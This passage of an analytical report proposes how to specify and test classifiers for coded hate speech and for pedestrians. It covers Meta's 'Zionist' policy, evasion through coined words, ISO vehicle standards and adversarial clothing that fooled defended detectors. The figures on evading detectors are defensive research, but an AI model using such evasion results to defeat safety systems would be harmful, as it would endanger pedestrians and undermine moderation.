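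The Oversight Board's *New Decision Sets Out Nuanced Approach to Allow Content Criticizing State Actions* treats the problem as distinguishing criticism of a state from attacks on people for their nationality. The Board recommended an exception for accusations that imply a reference to the state, either through the people accused, such as soldiers, or through the crime, such as an atrocity. The exception would probably protect many posts about war criminals, but reviewers would find it hard to apply, because the Board agreed with the removal of the post about Israelis even though it began with the word "genocide". Meta promised to explore the idea, but its current policy contains no such exception.

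On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote the whole policy and allowed much more than before (Schneider 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The Jerusalem Post's *Jewish groups pushed Meta to crack down on hate speech* reported that the company did not immediately answer when asked what had happened to the rule on "Zionist".

Meta's current policy still covers proxy words in general but doesn't mention "Zionist". It prohibits comparing Jews to rats and claiming that they control the media, so a post that says either about "Zionists" would violate it if Meta still counts the word as a proxy. The policy no longer lists statements that a group should not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes hate speech glorification* reports that Jordana Cutler, Meta's policy director for Israel and the Jewish diaspora, said after the July 2024 change that the company removes attacks on Zionists that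 invoke antisemitic tropes. Meta therefore seems to have kept at least part of the rule as internal guidance, but users can't confirm this from the published policy.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement about "Zionist" is factual. Both sides should welcome a model that could tell from the rest of a post whether the writer meant Jews in general or the Israeli government. In April 2026 Ben Good, Meta's director of content policy, said that language models are "really good at understanding coded language and context". Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026), which quotes him, also cites a report by the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, saying that Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content reported to it. That figure depends on what the organisation considered hateful, so some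 of the content may not have broken Meta's rules.

Even if everyone knew what each writer meant, they could still disagree about what to remove. Suppose someone writes that Zionists are war criminals and plainly means Israelis who support the war in Gaza. One reader would remove this as an attack on people for their nationality, and another would allow it as criticism of a government and its supporters.

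Let δ be the share of posts that two groups of people would label differently, and a the share that they would label the same way but the classifier gets wrong. On a disputed post, whatever the classifier does is an error according to exactly one group. On a post where the groups agree, a mistake counts as an error for both. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates according to each group, then

e₁ + e₂ = δ + 2a.

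Suppose two groups disagree about 200 of 1,000 posts about Zionists, and a classifier is wrong about 80 of the other 800. Both groups count those 80 as errors, and each disputed post is an error for one group, so their error rates add up to 36%. If the classifier got all 800 undisputed posts right, both groups would notice the improvement, but their error rates would still add up to 20%. If the platform trained that classifier on one group's labels, that group would see no errors and the other would see 200. Dividing the disputed posts equally would leave each group with 100.

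The remaining 20% can fall only if δ changes, which requires one group to persuade the other. Otherwise the platform has to choose a definition that many users will consider wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that a model like CoPE makes such choices more prominent, because companies can no longer blame technical limits for not making them.

Meta made a choice of this kind about Holocaust denial, which it could treat as hate speech or as a false statement that the platform would tolerate. No serious participant in the debate doubted that denial was false. Jewish Insider reports that groups such as the World Jewish Congress campaigned for four years before Meta prohibited denial in October 2020. Good says that Meta removes it because it is antisemitic, not because it is false. After the change, a classifier that applied Meta's rules perfectly would have had to remove a post that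 did nothing but deny the Holocaust, which it would previously have left up.

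## What the specification must state

Before anyone can build or test a classifier, the manufacturer or platform has to write a specification. It must define the class, but also state how often the classifier may be wrong, in which conditions, and what people might do to make it wrong. For adversarial patches, one formula expresses much of the specification.

### Error under the worst allowed change

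The ordinary error rate of a classifier f is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Robust risk is the share it gets wrong after someone has made the most damaging allowed change to each input:

R(f) = average over (x, y) of [max over x′ in P(x) of error(f(x′), y)].

Here x is an input, y is its true label, and P(x) is the set containing x and every changed version of it that the specification allows. The error is 1 if the classifier's output for x′ differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The formula keeps y fixed while x changes, so it assumes that no allowed change alters the input's true label.

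A patch fits this kind of specification well. For a photograph of a pedestrian, P(x) contains every version of the photograph with a printed area of limited size on the person's clothes, and y is "person" whatever pattern is printed there.

Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 people when they wear pattern A and 40 when they wear pattern B, including 15 it misses in both. At least one pattern hides each of 55 people, so the robust risk is at least 55%. This is higher than the rate for either pattern alone because the formula allows a different pattern for each photograph. Someone wearing one shirt can't switch patterns between frames, and the better shirt here hides 40%, so in that respect the formula overstates the risk. But nobody can try every pattern, and one that the testers never thought of may hide more people than A and B together.

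The result also depends heavily on the size that P allows. Zhang and colleagues pasted square patches onto photographs and tested a version of Faster R-CNN that limits unusually strong internal signals. At first, each side of a patch was a fifth of the diagonal of the box around the person, or about 38 cm for an adult 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide. The defended detector's average precision stayed above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended one. The defended detector lost this advantage when the researchers lengthened the sides by half, to about 57 cm on the same adult, and computed the patches against it.

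The specification needs to state patch sizes, distances and viewing angles. Otherwise, a manufacturer could test only small patches, or only the distances and angles at which its detector does best. Zhang and colleagues designed clothes to fool three versions of the detector at once. In images taken from the front, the clothes hid the wearer from every defended version more than 80% of the time, but most of the defences did better from the side.

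### Why the formula fails for coined words

Respelling fits the formula fairly well. P could contain every version of a post with up to three letters replaced by similar-looking digits, and a drug advertisement respelled this way would still be a drug advertisement. Coinage causes one problem with P and another with y.

Nobody can list every substitute in P, because any word can become the forum's next name for the minority if enough members agree to use it. If P contains only the substitutes people have already thought of, a classifier can score well and then fail a week later on a word outside the list.

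Letting P allow every possible text doesn't help. Suppose 2% of posts are hateful and only their writers adapt. If a classifier lets through even one text, such as "We're short of teaspoons", each of those writers can send it instead, so the classifier gets every hateful post wrong and its robust risk is at least 2%. A classifier that removes everything avoids these errors but is wrong about the other 98% of posts. The lowest possible robust risk is therefore 2%, and a platform can get it by removing nothing.

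The calculation goes wrong because a writer who really sends a remark about cutlery has given up the attack. P should contain only texts that express the same contempt to the intended readers. But that set depends on what those readers know, so it grows whenever they learn a new word.

The correct label can also change over time. "The teaspoons are back again" was a remark about cutlery but became an insult as the forum adopted the code. The specification therefore needs a dated label, yₜ(x), defined as the correct label for text x at time t. These labels have to come from people who know how the forum used the word at that time.

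### What stays constant and who may change the rest

Since P can't be listed for coined words, the specification has to describe what a change must leave intact. For a pedestrian, these are the physical facts that a person is in the road and is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. For coded hate speech, it is the contempt that the intended readers understand, so the class definition has to cover what a message conveys to them as well as its wording. Testers can then tell an evasion from an improvement, such as deleting the insult.

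The specification should then describe the people who may adapt, what they know, and what effort or loss adapting involves. Without this, the claim that a classifier withstands evasion is too vague, because a teenager who has seen a few messages blocked is a much weaker opponent than an engineer with a copy of the model. The specification should also identify the intended audience, since a code can't be so obscure that they fail to understand it. It should also cover harmless people who adapt, such as creators who mask ordinary words because they distrust the filter.

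### How the vehicle standards divide accident from attack

Car engineers have two standards for these matters, divided mainly by motive. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies, including those involving reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, which means "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The 2019 edition used "feature abuse" for intentional alterations to the system's operation. A revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and ISO has so far kept both exclusions.

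*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) covers deliberate attacks on the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to carry out a threat scenario. In such a scenario, compromising something worth protecting, such as a system's integrity or availability, leads to harm that involves the vehicle and affects a road user, which includes pedestrians and passengers.

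The table applies the two scope statements to cases like those already described. In principle, every case fits somewhere, but the entries are interpretations because neither statement mentions such cases.

| Case | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera | In scope | Out of scope, because nobody attacked |
| A car mistakes a flower on someone's shirt for a stop sign | In scope | Out of scope, because nobody attacked |
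| Someone wears the same shirt to make the car stop | Out of scope | In scope if engineers treat the car's perception as something to protect |
| A car misses someone whose clothes are meant to defeat surveillance cameras | Arguably in scope | Doubtful, because the wearer did not target the car |
| A man stands in front of a car to trap its passengers | Probably out of scope, as feature abuse | Doubtful, because the car perceives him correctly |

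The second and third rows involve the same shirt and the same camera image. The car can't detect the wearer's motive, and engineers would probably fix both cases in the same way. Yet the safety and security teams could each leave the shirt to the other, if the safety team considers it an attack and the security team considers it a weakness in perception.

The man in front of the car is harder to classify. ISO/SAE's definition of a weakness includes any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", so a security team could count the car's caution as a weakness and the blocked journey as a loss of availability. But the definition doesn't require this reading, and a team that thinks of cybersecurity as protection against hackers is unlikely to adopt it.

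ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing risk, but it doesn't prescribe a particular technology or solution, or supply a test that a pedestrian detector must pass. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) notes that specific attacks are outside the scope of ISO 21448, a safety standard, but uses that standard's improvement process to study what happens when someone compromises a vehicle's sensors. Engineers can therefore apply the safety standard's methods to such attacks.

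A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses wrong outputs from AI components. Its scope statement doesn't mention deliberate attacks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the ISO document's guidance on risks specific to machine learning, including weak robustness, as the most comprehensive, but concludes that neither safety analysis nor security analysis fully covers the ways perception can fail.

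One proposal is to analyze the same system for both safety and security. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control the car. Security engineers rate an attack by its impact and feasibility. The difference matters because once someone publishes a working method, the number of past attacks is a poor guide to how many will follow.

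In one example, an adversarial sticker on a vehicle makes the perception system classify the road as empty. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact and overall risk as high, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. In the safety analysis, the same weakness is a hazard that is especially hard to control in a highly automated car, where no driver is ready to take over. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on incident data, so they illustrate the method but can't show how likely such an attack is.

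*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) also connects the two fields. Researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, but the review argues that malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment in which a car has to work. It suggests that tests could also use computed patterns in place of bad weather and sensor failures.

A specification for "pedestrian" can avoid much of the difficulty by setting a limit that applies to people in patterned clothes, whatever their reason for wearing them, and naming the team that must meet it. Leaving this out would be a security matter, because ISO/SAE lists a missing requirement or specification as its first example of a weakness.

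### Limits for both kinds of error

Engineers can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The harassment tests by Chakrabarti and colleagues include some extreme cases.

| Model | Share of harassment found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 100% |
| CoPE | 78% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87% | 35% |

The specification must limit both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o raised few false alarms but missed five out of six harassing posts. Llama missed the fewest, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Each limit must also hold for every language separately, because good results in English can hide poor ones in Hindi.

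A limit on false alarms is better based on the share of harmless posts that the classifier removes than on the share of removals that are wrong, because the latter also depends on how common the code is.

A car also needs limits on both missed detections and false alarms, since needless braking causes crashes too. But a limit on misses per camera frame would be misleading, because a detector that fails in only 5% of frames can still be dangerous if those frames all fall in the last second before a collision. The limit should therefore apply to the whole approach and require detection while the car still has room to stop.

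### Tests with people who respond

An adaptive attacker knows about a defence and designs an attack to defeat it. Security engineers use the term penetration testing for tests that imitate real attacks in this way. Besides the clothes that defeated nine defences, Zhang and colleagues made two sets that each targeted a single defended version of the detector. The table shows how often three of the defended detectors missed the wearer.

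| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for training on altered images | Clothes made for limited internal signals | Clothes made for all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered images | 5.5% | 76.6% | 7.8% | 64.8% |
| Limiting strong internal signals | 95.3% | 46.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Painting over regions of dense detail | 78.9% | 83.6% | 96.9% | 87.5% |

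A manufacturer that trained its detector on altered images could truthfully report that clothes from two different sources fooled it less than 8% of the time, even though clothes made to fool that detector succeeded in more than three-quarters of images. In the bottom row, the painting defence did worst against clothes made to fool a different defence, so testers should try every attack they have and report the highest figure, which comes closest to robust risk.

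For coded hate speech, the testers should be people who can write for the community in question. They get the published policy and learn after each attempt whether the post stayed up, as a real user would. Other members of the community then say what each surviving post means to them. A surviving post counts as a successful evasion only if those readers recognise the contempt. Without this check, testers could defeat any classifier by writing gibberish. The specification should also fix the number of attempts, since a tester with 1,000 tries will find more gaps than one with ten.

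The results apply only to the version the testers attacked. When engineers change the defence, the testers have to start again.

### Words coined after the date

Adaptive testers who invent words can't reproduce what thousands of users will invent over the next year. To estimate how well a classifier will handle those new terms, a platform can train it only on material from before the specification's date and test it on terms that first appeared later.

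Most tests divide the material at random instead. Posts containing "teaspoons" then end up in both the training and test sets, so the classifier is scored on a word it has already seen. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their model on randomly chosen posts and policy versions that they had set aside. This was a sensible test of whether the model can apply an unfamiliar policy, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles vocabulary that appears later.

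Suppose a classifier catches 90% of coded uses when the code is old and 40% when it is new. If q is the share of coded uses that involve new codes, then

overall recall = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.9 − 0.5q.

For 1,000 coded uses, this gives the following results.

| Share of uses that are new | Old codes caught | New codes caught | Overall recall | New codes as a share of catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
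| 0% | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 20% | 720 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 200 | 65% | 31% |

Recall drops from 80% to 65% even though the classifier has not changed. If the specification requires recall of at least 70%, the classifier fails to meet that requirement once new codes make up more than 40% of coded uses.

The platform can't estimate the share of coded uses that are new from the classifier's catches alone. When half of all coded uses are new, new codes make up only 31% of what the classifier catches, because it misses most of them. Reviewers also have to check a sample of posts that the classifier let through, preferably from places where new codes tend to appear, since a random sample of the whole platform would contain very few.

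A single recall figure can also hide how much a classifier's recall will fall as new codes become more common. Another classifier that catches 82% of old codes and 72% of new ones would also have 80% recall when a fifth of uses are new, and would still catch 77% when half are new. The specification should therefore set separate minimum recall rates for old and new codes.

A language model may have learned a word from the web before the platform's specialists noticed it, so a word counts as new only if it appeared after both the specification's date and the end of the model's training data. Testers also need many different words. If 450 of 500 test posts contain the same coinage, the result mostly measures how well the classifier handles that one word. Scoring each word separately and then averaging the scores would avoid this.

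Testing a pedestrian detector on recordings made after its training is also useful. This checks whether new fashions, vehicles and streets reduce its performance, though there is much less reason to expect a large drop than in content moderation.

### Who decides, and when the text changes

Companies write moderation rules so that reviewers need as little personal judgement as possible. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, the rules often include instructions on when to pass a post on for closer examination. The specification must name who receives those posts and who makes the final decision in a boundary dispute.

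The specification must also explain how someone can challenge the result. In the EU, a user can complain to the platform and then take the case to an outside body, whose decisions aren't binding. *2023 factsheet DSA user rights* (2024), from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, adds that users can complain to a national regulator if a platform breaks the law, and that they always keep the right to go to court.

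An appeal should help correct the word list as well as restore the post. If the platform had restored the Kenyan commenter's comment but kept the word on the list, the software would have removed the next comment containing it. Whoever decides appeals therefore needs a way to report faulty entries to the people who maintain the list. Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, so the platform also needs readers to report posts it has missed.

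Manufacturers have to settle disputes about how to classify prams or mobility scooters before they release a car, because an appeal comes too late for a pedestrian the car has already hit. They also have to record each decision so that everyone who labels images applies it. A regulator can still challenge the decision later.

Every version of the specification needs a date, because a label is correct only under a particular version. If a platform changes its rules in March and tests the classifier on labels from February, it may record correct decisions as errors.

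The vehicle standards already cover work after release. A clause of ISO 21448 covers what manufacturers should observe in operation and how they should resolve the problems they find. ISO/SAE 21434 includes continual monitoring, incident response and the management of vulnerabilities until support for the product ends. The draft AI document covers the model itself in more detail, and ISO lists retraining, renewed validation, approval and deployment among its topics.

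A platform needs similar events that oblige it to act, such as the discovery of a new code or a fall in recall on new codes to below the limit. A series of successful appeals about the same word should lead to a review, as should evidence that a word has lost its coded meaning. Without that last trigger, the list would only grow, and it would catch more and more people who use the words innocently.

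### What to publish and what to withhold

In the EU, Article 14 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022) requires providers to explain in their terms and conditions any restrictions they place on what users post. As reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the article covers the policies, procedures, measures and tools used for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. Providers must also explain how their complaint system works, in clear, plain and unambiguous language.

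Restrictions include suspending an account, removing a post or stopping it from earning money, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *DSA decoded 7 the small print terms and conditions*. Very large platforms and services used mainly by minors have additional duties. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* argues that Article 14 could in principle let users invoke fundamental rights such as freedom of expression against a platform, provided those who apply it follow European and international human rights standards.

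Article 14 doesn't mention listed words, thresholds or test posts, so a platform can argue that describing a tool in general terms meets its duty. That argument is weaker when an unpublished instruction changes which posts a rule covers, as any internal guidance Meta still has on "Zionist" would.

The case for secrecy is that writers adapt to whatever they can read. Someone who knows the platform has listed "teaspoons" can switch to "Tuesdays" the same day. Someone who doesn't know may keep using the old word, which gives the platform more examples to learn from. A public list of slurs can also teach them to people who want to use them.

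But writers who test the filter soon learn much of what it blocks, so secrecy can only delay evasion. It also leaves harmless users guessing, like the Chinese film narrators, and prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that platforms rarely release their internal test sets, and that even when a system's categories are public, the data behind its thresholds often remain private.

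Most of the specification can be public without helping evaders much. If the platform publishes the definition, exceptions, error limits, test results and appeal procedure, harmless users know what to expect and outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises. The platform has better reason to withhold the current watch list and the test posts, which would lose their value as tests if model developers trained on them. Each withheld term should have a review date, so that a mistake doesn't stay hidden indefinitely. When the platform removes a post, it should still tell the user which expression caused the removal, even though this reveals part of the list, because the user can't make a sensible appeal without knowing.

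Manufacturers lose nothing by publishing their definition of a pedestrian, since almost nobody wants to fall outside it. But they have reason to withhold a pattern that defeats the perception system of a car already on sale, at least until they have fixed the weakness.

### The two specifications side by side

The entries below are a proposal based on the cases in this report, and any real specification would need numbers for its limits.

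| Field | "Pedestrian" | "Coded hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Class definition | A person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider | A post that expresses contempt for people because of a protected characteristic, in a form that outsiders or software are likely to misread |
| What must stay constant | A person is in the road, whatever they wear | The intended readers still understand the contempt |
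| Allowed changes | Printed patterns up to a full set of clothes, at stated distances and angles | Known operations such as respelling, and new words that nobody can list in advance |
| True label | Fixed | Valid for a stated date and community |
| Who may adapt | A few people, such as those avoiding cameras or trying to stop the car | Anyone who fears removal, including harmless writers |
| What they know | Anything from nothing to full access to the detector | The published rules and what happened to earlier posts |
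| What it costs them | Making the clothes, and the danger of being hit | A moment for a respelling, or lost readers for a new word |
| Limit on misses | Per approach, with room left to stop, both with and without patterned clothes | Separate limits for old codes, new codes and each language |
| Limit on false alarms | Needless braking per distance driven | Share of harmless posts removed, for each language and affected group |
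| Adaptive test | Clothes computed against the current detector, with the worst result reported | Community members rewrite posts, and other members confirm the meaning |
| Test split by date | Recordings made after the detector's training | Many different terms that appeared after the specification's date and the model's training |
| Who decides disputes | A named safety team before release, subject to the regulator | Reviewers who know the community, then a named policy team |
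| Appeal | Complaint to the regulator or a court case | The platform, an outside body, the national regulator or a court |
| Events that force a new dated version | A serious crash, a working attack or a new kind of road user | A new code, a code that has lost its hateful meaning, a broken error limit or repeated successful appeals |
| Published | Definition, limits and test results | Definition, exceptions, limits, test results and appeal procedure |
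| Withheld | Working attack patterns, until engineers fix the weakness | Current watch list and test posts, with review dates |
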